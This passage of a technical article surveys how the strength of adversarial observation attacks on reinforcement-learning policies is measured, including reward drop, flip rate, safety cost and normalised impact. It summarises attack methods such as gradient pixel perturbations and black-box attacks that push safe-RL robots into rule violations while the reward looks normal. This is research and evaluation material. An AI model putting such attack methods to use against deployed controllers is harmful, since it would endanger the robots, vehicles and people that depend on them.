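# Measuring the strength of attacks on sequential decision policies: reward drop, action flip rate and combined attack scores

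## Attacks on control policies and what a measure of their strength must state

A control policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a game-playing program, it turns the picture on the screen into a joystick move; in a robot, it turns sensor readings into motor commands. Most current policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to favour actions that earn more reward. As with other neural networks, a very small, carefully chosen change to the input can change the output a great deal. Researchers call making such a change an adversarial attack, and since 2017 they have published many attacks on policies, along with numbers meant to measure how strong each one is. Some measure how much reward the policy loses, some how often its action changes, and some combine both with the resources needed to run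 the attack.

### The decision loop

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a true state $s_t$, and the policy receives an observation $o_t$ of it, such as a screen image, which may omit part of the state. The policy picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, often partly by chance, and returns a reward $r_t$, a number that may be zero or negative. This repeats until the end of the episode, such as one game of Pong. A policy $\pi$ can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each observation, or stochastic, with a probability for each action.

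The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted version,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won at once. Papers on attacks tend to report the plain, undiscounted sum, and "return" means the plain sum from here on.

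Two further quantities measure the return expected from a point partway through an episode. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives the standard definitions. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the discounted return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps following $\pi$. The Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the discounted return it can expect from that state if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. In Pong, "up" and "down" have nearly the same Q-value when the ball is at the far side of the screen, but their Q-values can differ by a whole point when the ball is about to arrive.

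### One attacked step in Pong

An observation attack changes the observation the policy receives but not the true state of the environment. The policy under attack, called the victim, has finished training and stays fixed throughout the test. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. In the most common version, the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Many papers state the budget in multiples of 1/255 because an 8-bit image has 256 levels of brightness.

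The classic illustration is an attack on a deep Q-network (DQN) in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). The network estimates a Q-value for every joystick action and takes the action with the highest value. Its input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1.

While the ball is in flight, the network gives the highest Q-value to a good move on the clean images. The attacker intercepts the images before they reach the network. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would do more to weaken the network's preference for that move, then shifts the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. On the altered images, a different action has the highest Q-value, and the game executes that action. The attack does not change the ball's path, but the paddle is now in the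 wrong place and misses the ball, so the victim loses the point.

In this example the altered images were so close to the clean ones that rounding them to 8 bits would restore the originals. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change, which lets the attacker concentrate it on a handful of pixels. The best attack under that limit painted a fake ball lower than the real one.

### Why a classifier's error rate does not carry over

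Attack strength is harder to define for a policy than for an image classifier. For a classifier, we can count how many images in a fixed test set the attack causes it to mislabel. This count relies on three conditions that don't hold for a policy: each image has a known correct label, no image depends on the answer to the previous one, and (in the simplest scoring) every mistake counts the same.

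Control tasks have no labels that give the correct action in each state. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the victim plays well and counted its own top choice as correct. That is reasonable for a strong Pong player, but if the policy is mediocre, an attack that changes its action may well improve it. An "error" here only means a difference from what the policy would have done without the attack.

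The steps also depend on one another. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARB4WM* that a perturbed observation can change the current action, the states that follow and the accumulated return. After one changed action, every later observation comes from a different game than the policy would otherwise have played. The damage may appear long after the step that caused it, which Wu and colleagues give as one reason attacks on policies are harder to evaluate than attacks on one-shot predictions.

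Some mistakes reduce reward far more than others. In Pong, the paddle can move anywhere for many frames while the ball is travelling away without losing reward, provided it gets back in time. Lin and colleagues exploited this in 2017 with an attack that perturbs an observation only when the gap between the victim's preferences for its most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), which reviewed the experiments, reports that perturbing 25% of the observations this way did as much damage as perturbing all of them, across five Atari games. If both attacks succeed equally often at the steps they perturb, the attack on every observation would appear four times as strong when measured by error rate, even though both reduced reward by the same amount.

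### What must stand beside the number

A figure such as "the attack halves the return" means little without the victim, the budget, the attacker's access, the number of attacked steps, the number of episodes and the goal. Each of these can greatly change the figure.

A measure of an attack's strength must state which policy was attacked, and naming the game it plays is not enough. Huang and colleagues attacked policies from three training algorithms on the same games, and the DQN policies proved more vulnerable than the TRPO and A3C policies, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Two runs of the same algorithm can also produce policies that play differently, so the team trained five policies for each pairing of game and algorithm and attacked up to three that scored within 80% of the best. The description of the victim must also include any filter placed in front of the network,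 because Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found in *RoAd-RL* that some commonly used defences can do more harm than the attacks they are supposed to stop.

A limit on an attack's size must state how change is measured as well as how much is allowed. An input of four 84-by-84-pixel images has 28,224 brightness values. If each value can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack is invisible. If the rule instead limits the total change to $\epsilon$ times the number of values, the attacker can change brightness by $0.001 \times 28{,}224 \approx 28$ units, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. Huang and colleagues found that, at equal $\epsilon$, the total-change rule allowed the largest falls in performance.

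An attacker's access usually means what the attacker knows about the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them but may train a substitute policy on the same game, build perturbations against it and hope that they transfer to the victim. Huang and colleagues found that attacks did less damage when the attacker had to use a substitute, and less still when the attacker did not know the victim's training algorithm, although the return still fell significantly for most games.

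Access also covers where the attacker can intervene. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness level. If the attacker could only alter an 8-bit screen image, rounding would erase the change before it reached the network. Attacks this small therefore assume the attacker can write directly to the network's input.

The number of attacked steps matters for the reason Lin's experiment showed, and so does their timing. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on every frame, on half of the sequence and on sparse, periodic frames, and found early or frequent perturbations especially harmful. The term "attacked step" can also be ambiguous. Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment by Kos and Song on a Pong agent still in training, in which the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked almost as well as computing a new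 one for every frame. The attack covers every frame if one counts perturbations applied, but only a tenth of them if one counts perturbations computed.

The number of episodes matters because the games and many of the policies involve chance, so a single attacked game is weak evidence of an attack's strength. Huang and colleagues averaged results over ten episodes.

Whether lost reward is the right measure depends on the attack's goal. A second attack by Lin and colleagues tried to lure the victim into a chosen state within 40 steps, so the natural measure is how often the victim reached that state, which was about 70% of the time in three of five games. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes an attack in which Hussenot and colleagues used perturbed images to make a DQN player of Space Invaders follow a different policy. The player's score rose close to the level of a stronger agent called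 Rainbow, so the attack has negative strength when measured by reward drop, even though it worked as intended.

### From return curves to competing benchmarks

The first measure was a curve of average return against the attack budget $\epsilon$, which Huang and colleagues plotted for four Atari games and three training algorithms. A faster fall indicated a stronger attack. In many cases $\epsilon = 0.001$ was enough to cut performance by half or more. The curves show the effect of the budget directly, but each is in its own game's points, and they do not give a single number for each attack.

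Later papers chose their own measures of attack strength. By 2018, Behzadan and Munir found the metrics in use "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". Some papers reported the smallest $\epsilon$ at which an attack succeeds, while others reported the number of steps needed to reach the attacker's objective or the percentage of perturbations that transfer between models. Mean return was the only measure in common use.

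Two years later, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed more proposals but still judged them "not sufficient". One was "adversarial regret", the reward of the unperturbed agent minus that of the perturbed agent after an episode. Another, the "performance gap", is much the same subtraction. Two others were the share of steps on which the victim takes the action the attacker wanted, and the number of consecutive states an attacker must perturb before the policy fails completely. One proposal defined a policy's "test-time robustness" as the largest regret an attacker can achieve, so a higher robustness score means a weaker policy. These overlapping and confusing names help explain why no common vocabulary took hold.

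The field has not settled on a standard, although three candidates appeared in 2026. In 2025 Wu and colleagues wrote that a unified standard "is still lacking" and that evaluations centre on performance and give too little attention to safety constraints, computing requirements and real-time demands. In June 2026 Mohan and colleagues published a benchmark with several kinds of measure, including the drop in return, the average over the worst episodes and the area under the curve of return against $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues published another benchmark that month, whose main metric is an area under the curve scaled by clean performance. In September *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first unified library for robust training methods and learned attacks, and warned that results depend strongly on how the evaluator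 tunes the attack's settings.

### The WMAttack study

Guo, Fu and colleagues (May 2026) start from that sensitivity to settings in *WMAttack*. They argue that a weak, hand-tuned attack makes a policy look more robust than it is, but that trying every setting is impractical because each trial means playing whole episodes. They treat evaluation as a search for a strong attack within a limited number of trials. Most of the worked examples in the following sections come from their tables.

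The main victim is DreamerV3, an agent built around a world model, which is a learned model of its environment. An encoder compresses images into an internal state, the world model predicts how that state will evolve, and the policy chooses actions from it. The state also carries information from earlier observations, so a perturbed image can affect later actions even if it doesn't change the current one. The tests cover 26 Atari games and 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents make simulated bodies balance, swing or walk. Smaller tests, on ten tasks per suite, use the agents DreamerV2, TD-MPC2 and IRIS.

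The search is over attack configurations. A configuration is one attack method with all its settings, including the budget, the number of optimisation steps, the number of restarts and a rule for spreading effort over the episode. The "fixed" rule gives every evaluated decision point the same effort, while the "margin-linear" rule gives a decision point more effort the more strongly the policy prefers one action there.

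The methods come from five families. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR use gradient ascent on a loss function. FAB searches for the nearest point at which the output changes, and PhysCond-WMA targets weaknesses specific to world models. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries square patches. It was too slow for the main Atari runs, so those use the other four families, while the control tasks use all five.

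The budgets are much larger than the 0.001 that Huang used to degrade policies in 2017. The listed search range for most families runs from 2/255 to 20/255, roughly 8 to 80 times Huang's budget on an equally wide brightness scale. Guo and colleagues say that exact values may vary between runs, and the best configurations for six of the Atari games use 22/255 or 26/255, above that range.

The study compares three search methods using the same victims, search space and evaluation budget. Random search draws configurations without using earlier results. The "Claudini-style" baseline adapts a system that automates the discovery of attacks on language models, and uses earlier results to propose new configurations. WMAttack also uses feedback, with a language model generating proposals, but it starts from configurations that worked on tasks where the victim's internal states looked similar. It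 screens candidates in trial runs that use little compute, then retests the promising ones over more episodes. For each task, the study keeps the configuration with the best overall score, and the main results average the selected configurations' results over the tasks.

The main table has columns for running time, Drop, Flip and Utility. Drop is the loss of return, scaled by the size of the clean return. Flip is the share of decision points at which the attack changes the selected action. Utility, the score that guides the search, is Drop plus a weighted Flip, minus penalties for running time and for variation in results between episodes.

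## What a fall in reward records and what it misses

The most direct measure of an attack's damage is a subtraction. An evaluator runs the victim without the attack, runs it again with the attack, and takes the difference in return. If $J_0$ is the expected clean return and $J_\delta$ is the expected return under attack $\delta$, the reward drop is

$$\Delta = J_0 - J_\delta .$$

Nobody can observe these expectations directly, so evaluators average over episodes. With $n$ clean returns $R_i$ and $m$ attacked returns $R'_j$, the estimate is

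$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R'_j .$$

For example, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, attacked an A3C policy that plays the Atari game Bank Heist. The policy averaged 1,109.0 points over 20 clean runs, then 1,102.5, 534.5 and 115.0 at attack budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The reward drops are 6.5, 574.5 and 994.0 Bank Heist points. In Pong, the drop cannot exceed 42 points, the difference between a 21–0 win and a 0–21 loss, so drops from different games need rescaling before they are compared.

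The "adversarial regret" that Ilahi and colleagues list is the same subtraction. Behzadan and Hsu used it in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) to rank three policies, training an adversary against each one. With at most five perturbations, the adversary reached a regret of 462.5 against a DQN policy, 268.2 against PPO2 and 224 against A2C, which made DQN the least robust. A limit of ten didn't separate the policies this way, because about 7.5 perturbations were already enough to reach the maximum regret, and a larger budget can't increase the drop beyond that.

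### Delayed damage and recovery

The return sums the rewards from the whole episode, so the reward drop includes losses that occur long after the perturbed step. Any reward the victim later recovers reduces the drop.

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, where many nearby positions lead to similar futures, an attacker can wipe out nearly all the information in an observation and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same corruption makes crossing almost impossible. An attack that spoils a hundred observations on open ground might therefore produce a reward drop near zero, while one that spoils a few on the bridge makes the agent lose all the reward it would have earned on the other side. Reward drop captures this difference without anyone having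 to identify which steps mattered.

### Two attacks with the same mean drop

Suppose a victim scores 20 in every clean game. One attack cuts every score to 10, while another leaves half the games at 20 and cuts the rest to 0. If the victim were a delivery robot, the first attack would be like making every parcel late, and the second like stopping half the parcels from arriving while the rest came on time. Both attacks have a mean drop of 10, so that figure alone doesn't distinguish them.

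Quantiles can distinguish the two attacks. The 10th percentile of attacked return is 10 for the attack that halves the score in every game and 0 for the other. Failure rates can also distinguish them. If a score below 5 counts as failure, the rates are 0% and 50%, respectively. The evaluator has to fix that threshold before seeing the results, since a threshold of 15 would give 100% and 50% and reverse the ranking of the attacks.

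Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst few per cent of episodes. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports the lowest return under attack and the averages over the worst 1% and 5% of episodes. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it compares two robust training methods under the same attack. Policies trained with SA-Reg had a lowest return of 714 and averaged 993 over their worst 5% of episodes. For Radial, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, the figures were 1,726 and 1,766. So SA-Reg's bad episodes differed much more in return than Radial's, which were all about equally bad. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations of roughly 730 to 820. Tail measures also need many episodes, because the worst 1% of a 50-episode test is half an episode.

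### When the attack raises the return

Sometimes an attack raises the reward, making the drop negative. Oikarinen and colleagues saw this on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, with two DQN policies trained to withstand perturbations. Their attack was untargeted, meaning it was designed to change the victim's action regardless of how the new action would affect the score.

| Freeway victim | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
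|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 |

For RADIAL-DQN, the drops are −0.15, −0.2 and 4.1. Results were similar in CoinRun and Jumper, two games with randomly generated levels. On CoinRun's training levels, a robustly trained policy's reward rose from 7.12 without an attack to 7.34 at the largest attack budget.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the victim's original path through the game was probably not the best one, so a changed action can lead to a better path. They take the rises in reward as a sign that untargeted attacks are weak. Their explanation makes sense, but chance may be enough to account for the rises. The standard errors on the RADIAL-DQN averages are 0.19 without an attack and 0.13 under attack at 3/255, so chance alone could easily produce a rise of 0.2. The CoinRun rise is also about the size one would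 expect from chance, even with each average taken over 1,000 episodes.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger rise. An A2C policy playing Qbert averaged 13,564 points without noise and 14,394 under random noise, a reward drop of −830. Each average covers five episodes, with standard deviations of 1,717 and 1,086, so this rise too looks like luck. Under computed perturbations with the same budget, the same policy scored between 47 and 437.

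Qiaoben and colleagues show why changing the victim's action can be the wrong aim for an attacker. In their small example grid, the routes to the best and worst squares both turn right at the same junction. A good policy turns right there, so an attack that changes the policy's action at every step steers it away from the worst square as well as the best.

Their own attack avoids the problem by first training a policy to score as badly as possible, then choosing perturbations that make the victim imitate it. A DQN policy for Space Invaders scored 509.0 without an attack, 216.8 under random noise, 171.8 under a ten-step untargeted attack and zero under the imitation attack. Anyone who had tried only the untargeted attack would have recorded a drop of 337 and might have thought the policy partly robust.

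An evaluator should keep negative estimates of reward drop as they are. Suppose two harmless attacks have estimated drops of +1 and −1. Their average is 0, which is correct. If the evaluator replaces the −1 with 0, the average becomes 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the attacks reduce reward.

### Return can hold up while safety fails

Reward drop misses any harm that isn't reflected in the reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the designer defines a safety cost separate from the reward and trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping that cost under a limit. An attack can then do great harm by raising the safety cost without reducing the return much.

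Fan, Jiang and colleagues measured both in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026). They attacked five simulated controllers, which operate two cars and two drones in Bullet-Safety-Gym and one car in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Each step that breaks a safety rule incurs a cost of 1. The rule is to stay inside a boundary in the two "Circle" tasks, to stay in a corridor and under a speed limit in the two "Run" tasks, and to stay under 10 km/h in MetaDrive. Episodes last up to 300 steps in Bullet-Safety-Gym and up to 1,001 in MetaDrive. They ran 50 episodes for every combination of controller, attack and budget.

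The attacker never queries the victim or sees its weights. It has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and can practise in a matching environment. From these it builds a stand-in for the victim, a model that predicts the next observation, and a score for how unsafe a state looks. At each step it searches for a perturbation that would make the stand-in move towards an unsafe-looking state, and feeds the perturbed observation to the victim. The recordings needn't come from the victim. Across 11 pairs of policies, attacks built from a different policy's recordings caused a median of 1.03 times as much cost as attacks built from the victim's own.

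| Mean safety cost per episode | Clean | Smallest budget | Largest budget shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |

In 12 of the 15 pairings of task and budget, the attack caused more cost than random noise. The exceptions were CarRun at its smallest budget and DroneRun at its two smaller ones. In 7 of the 12 it also beat attacks that used the victim's own estimates of future reward and cost.

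On MetaDrive, the clean return was 256.5, and the returns under attack at three budgets were 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7. At the middle budget, the car broke the speed limit several times per episode, which it had almost never done before the attack, but the reward drop was only 0.7, which on its own would suggest that the attack had failed.

In DroneRun, mean return under attack rose from 829.0 to 963.9 as the budget grew, while the safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. The clean return was 1,137, so the reward drop shrank from 308 to 173. By reward drop, the attack with the larger budget is the weaker one, even though it made the drone break a rule on most of its 300 steps. A likely reason is that the Run tasks give more reward for going faster. Some CarRun victims that drove more slowly earned 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853 for the standard victim, and at the two smaller budgets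 the attack caused them no safety cost.

An attacker can exploit this. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Liu and colleagues, who released the Bullet victims, found that an attack designed to *maximise* the victim's reward breaks safety rules as effectively as one that maximises the cost directly. It is also harder to detect, because an operator who watches only the return sees nothing wrong.

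Fan and colleagues also tested defended victims. The most effective defence adds a training term that discourages the policy from changing its output under perturbation. On CarCircle, one version cut the cost under attack from 96.8 to 0.8 at a budget of 0.10. But the defence also lowered clean return, which fell from 1,137 to 553 on DroneRun. A policy that starts at 553 has less reward to lose, so a small unscaled drop under attack may only mean that the defence had already lowered the return.

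### Early endings

Safety cost per episode can also mislead. It equals the cost per step times the number of steps, so an attack that crashes the victim can lower the total by ending the episode early.

This happened on DroneCircle, where raising the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. The total cost rose to 54.82 at a budget of 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at 0.10. If episodes at 0.20 had lasted 100 steps on average, their total cost would have been 26.4, slightly below the 27.18 recorded at the weakest budget, even though the drone was leaving its boundary almost three times as often per step. MetaDrive has a related gap, because collisions and leaving the road end the episode but carry no cost. A car that crashes while obeying the speed limit therefore has a total cost of zero.

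Return depends on episode length in the same way. Suppose a walking robot normally earns 3 points per step for 300 steps, for a return of 900. An attack that makes it limp for all 300 steps, earning 1.5 points per step, reduces the return to 450. So does an attack that has no effect until step 150, when the robot falls over and the episode ends. The reward drop is 450 in both cases, and only the episode length distinguishes them. If the robot instead loses a point per step until it reaches a goal, a crash can raise the return. A robot that normally arrives after 200 steps scores −200. If an attack makes it crash at step 50, with no penalty for crashing, it scores −50, so the reward drop is −150 even though the robot never reaches the goal.

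Evaluators can report episode length and termination rate beside the reward totals, or penalize the missing steps when an episode ends early. Fan and colleagues do the first, and they also did the second when they attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. If the robot left the track, every remaining step of the 300-step segment counted as a violation. Their attack drove it off in 17 of 19 segments, after a median of 93 steps, and the mean penalty was 65.2% of the maximum. The robot never left the track under random noise or with no attack, and the mean penalties were 8.0% and 9.0%, respectively.

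### Attackers who want a particular behaviour

Some attackers don't care how much reward the victim loses. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack that minimises the robot's reward steers it away from the coins, which doesn't help an attacker who wants it to hit the bomb. For that attacker, a large reward drop would be a poor measure of whether the attack had worked.

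Their method, RAT, learns the desired behaviour from preferences between pairs of short clips, which a script supplied in the experiments. It trains a policy to behave that way and, at the same time, an attacker whose perturbations make the victim act like that policy. The victims were simulated robot arms. In the "manipulation" tests, the attacker's goal was to make the arm bring an object within 5 cm of a location far from the intended one. In the "opposite" tests, the goal was the reverse of the trained skill, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The paper reports the percentage of 30 episodes in which the attacker succeeded.

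| Attack success (%) | RAT | SA-RL | SA-RL with true target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: Door Lock | 87.0 | 39.5 | 76.5 |
| Manipulation: Window Close | 72.5 | 23.5 | 99.0 |
| Manipulation: Drawer Close | 76.0 | 4.0 | 57.5 |
| Manipulation: Faucet Close | 91.0 | 4.5 | 66.5 |
| Opposite: Door Lock | 99.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opposite: Window Close | 99.0 | 20.0 | 63.0 |
| Opposite: Drawer Close | 92.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
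| Opposite: Faucet Close | 96.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

SA-RL is an older attack that normally trains an adversary to minimise the victim's reward. Bai and colleagues retrained it to pursue the target behaviour, using either the learned preferences or the true reward for that behaviour. In the manipulation tests, RAT did better on every task except Window Close. Because SA-RL was retrained, these tests compare ways of reaching a target behaviour. They don't test the paper's opening claim that attacks which minimise reward are bad at producing chosen behaviours, although the coin example makes that claim plausible.

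In a separate experiment in the same paper, Bai and colleagues measured the return of four kinds of robustly trained policy on four tasks under RAT, SA-RL and a third attack, PA-AD. RAT produced the lowest return in only 5 of the 16 cases. Many of the differences between attacks are small compared with the variation between episodes, and the attacked policies differ from those in the success-rate tests. Still, RAT looks unremarkable when measured by reward, even though its success rate was above 90% on most of the opposite tasks.

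Older measures for targeted attacks count actions or steps. Kiourti and colleagues, whose metrics Ilahi and colleagues review, counted how often the victim took the attacker's chosen action. *SEBA* (2025) adapts this to continuous control by counting a step as a success if one component of the executed action, such as the force at one joint, falls inside a target interval. Such a count needs a baseline measured without the attack, because if the interval covers a quarter of the possible range and the victim's actions are spread evenly across that range, the success rate is already 25%.

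Kiourti and colleagues also measured time to failure, counted in consecutive perturbed states. Another example is the median of 93 steps before Fan's robot left the track. This measure is useful when an operator might notice the attack and intervene, but it depends on a clear definition of failure. Failure is clear when a robot leaves the track, but not when a Qbert player scores half its usual points.

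### The case for keeping to reward

A good reply to most of these complaints is that the fault lies in the reward, not in the subtraction. If hitting the bomb matters, the designer should give it a large penalty. An attack that minimises reward will then steer the agent towards the bomb, and the reward drop will be large when the agent hits it. If the reward includes everything that matters, correctly weighted, the drop in expected return equals the harm done.

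The DroneRun figures show how this would work. Suppose each rule-breaking step costs $\lambda$ points of reward. The adjusted return is $829.0 - 8.68\lambda$ at the smallest budget and $963.9 - 256.14\lambda$ at the largest. The larger budget does more damage whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{963.9 - 829.0}{256.14 - 8.68} \approx 0.55 .$$

The clean drone earns about 3.8 points per step over a full episode, so even a modest penalty ranks the attacks sensibly. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward drops are 317 and 429.

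For an Atari game, where the only goal is a high score, this reply seems right. For a robot, someone has to choose $\lambda$, and safe reinforcement learning keeps cost separate from reward largely to avoid deciding how many metres of progress a collision is worth. Bai and colleagues argue that rewards can't express complex safety requirements well enough. When the designer can't choose $\lambda$ with any confidence, it is better to report return and safety cost side by side.

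Even if the reward is complete, a fall in it measures only the owner's loss, which may differ from the attacker's success. Hussenot's attack on the Space Invaders player, for example, raised the score even though the attacker was choosing the moves.

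## Comparing reward drops across games with different scoring

Under the weakest attack that Oikarinen and colleagues tried, an undefended DQN policy lost 42 points in Pong and another lost 43,390 points in Road Runner. Both fell to the lowest score their game allows. The drops differ a thousandfold only because points in Road Runner come in hundreds. To average drops over many games, or to compare how badly attacks damaged different policies, researchers have to divide each drop by a number that reflects the game's scoring.

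The choice of divisor doesn't affect the ranking of attacks on one victim in one game, because the divisor is the same positive number for every attack. The choice matters when one figure combines results from several games or victims.

### Four divisors

Guo and colleagues divide by the size of the clean return plus one. With $J_0$ for the clean return and $J_\delta$ for the attacked return, as before, the normalised reward drop is

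$$D = \frac{J_0 - J_\delta}{|J_0| + 1}.$$

The absolute value keeps the divisor positive when the clean return is negative, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. An evaluator can compute $D$ from the clean and attacked returns alone. But reading $D$ as the share of performance lost assumes that a policy scoring zero achieved nothing, which is false in Pong, where a score of zero is a draw.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, divides instead by the distance from the clean return to the game's fixed minimum score, $m$. The result is the normalised impact,

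$$I = \frac{J_0 - J_\delta}{J_0 - m}.$$

An $I$ of 0 means the attack did no harm, and 1 means it lowered the victim's score to the bottom of the scale. Korkmaz used $I$ to compare a computed attack with crude changes that need no knowledge of the policy, such as brightening the screen or shifting it by a pixel or two. Scores under attack range from about −21 in Pong to about 4,000 in Time Pilot, so averaging them would be meaningless, but the impacts are comparable. In all five games, a slight change of perspective had at least as much impact as the computed attack. The difference was negligible in Pong (0.996 against 0.995) and large in James Bond (0.865 against 0.451).

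A third option replaces the fixed minimum with the average score of a policy that picks actions at random:

$$I_{\text{rand}} = \frac{J_0 - J_\delta}{J_0 - J_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here 1 means that the attack wiped out everything training had added.

The fourth comes from the usual way of reporting Atari results. As Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe it, researchers rescale each game's score so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The drop in this human-normalised score is

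$$H = \frac{J_0 - J_\delta}{J_{\text{human}} - J_{\text{rand}}}.$$

This divisor doesn't depend on the victim. Dividing by it expresses the loss as a multiple of the gap between a human player's score and a random player's, so a victim that plays better than humans can have a normalized loss above 1.

At a budget of 1/255, the attack reduced three of the four undefended DQN policies to the minimum score in their games. The random and human scores used below come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3.

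| Game | Clean | Attacked | $D$ | $I$ | $I_{\text{rand}}$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Road Runner | 43,390 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.54 |

All three victims lost as much score as they could, and $I$ is 1 for each. $D$ is almost twice as large for Pong as for the others, because Pong scores go below zero. $H$ is about five times as large for Road Runner, because that victim started at more than five times human level. $H$ fairly describes how much skill the attack destroyed, but a single game can strongly affect its mean. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two well-known agents score more than 50 times human level on James Bond. Ruining one of those agents on that game alone would add about 0.9 to the mean of $H$ over 55 games.

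### What happens when the scoring changes

Suppose a designer changes a game's scoring so that every return $J$ becomes $aJ + b$, with $a$ positive. The minimum becomes $am + b$, and the two measures become

$$I' = \frac{(aJ_0 + b) - (aJ_\delta + b)}{(aJ_0 + b) - (am + b)} = \frac{a(J_0 - J_\delta)}{a(J_0 - m)} = I,$$

$$D' = \frac{a(J_0 - J_\delta)}{|aJ_0 + b| + 1}, \quad \text{which generally differs from } D.$$

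The random-policy and human-normalised versions are unaffected for the same reason as $I$: both their reference points move with the scoring.

Changing how a task is scored can have a large effect on $D$, even when the victim's behaviour is identical. If a victim falls from the top score to the bottom on a task scored from 0 to 1,000, $D$ is 1,000/1,001, or almost exactly 1. If the same task is scored from 0 to 1, $D$ is 1/2. On a scale from −500 to 500, $D$ is 1,000/501, or about 2. On a scale from −1,000 to 0, the clean return is 0 and $D$ is 1,000.

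The proof for $I$ covers a constant added to the whole return, not a constant added at every step. In the earlier example, the walking robot's return fell from 900 to 450 whether it limped for all 300 steps or fell over at step 150. If the minimum return is 0, $I$ is 0.5 in both cases. If the robot also earns an extra point per step for staying upright, its clean return is 1,200, and it earns 750 when it limps and 600 when it falls. A robot that falls at once still earns nothing, so the minimum stays at 0, and $I$ is now 0.375 for the limp and 0.5 for the fall. It's reasonable for $I$ to change, because rewarding the robot for staying upright changes the task.

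There is a simple relation between the two measures:

$$D = I \times \frac{J_0 - m}{|J_0| + 1}.$$

Averaging $D$ over games therefore weights each game's impact by an amount that depends on its scoring. The weight is close to 1 for a game that starts at 0 and awards hundreds of points, and 1.91 for a perfect Pong player. Suppose one attack has full impact on the Pong policy above and half impact on the Freeway policy, while a second attack does the reverse. Both have a mean $I$ of 0.75, but the first has a mean $D$ of 1.20 and the second 0.96, so the attack that works better on Pong looks a quarter stronger.

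The weight also depends on how well the victim plays. The next table shows Pong players of different strengths, assuming that an attack lowers each player's score to −21.

| Clean return | Points lost | $D$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 42 | 1.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | 2.82 | 1 |
| 0 | 21 | 21.00 | 1 |
| −10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

Under attack, a player that normally draws loses half as many points as a perfect player, but its $D$ is eleven times as large. The 1 in the divisor was added to prevent division by zero. In a game with negative scores, when the clean return is near zero, the divisor is close to 1 and $D$ is roughly the raw drop in points.

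The DeepMind Control Suite avoids these problems because every task is scored from 0 to 1,000. For any policy that earns at least 100, $D$ and $I$ differ by less than 1%, so $D$ is effectively the share of the return that the victim lost.

### Where the scale should end

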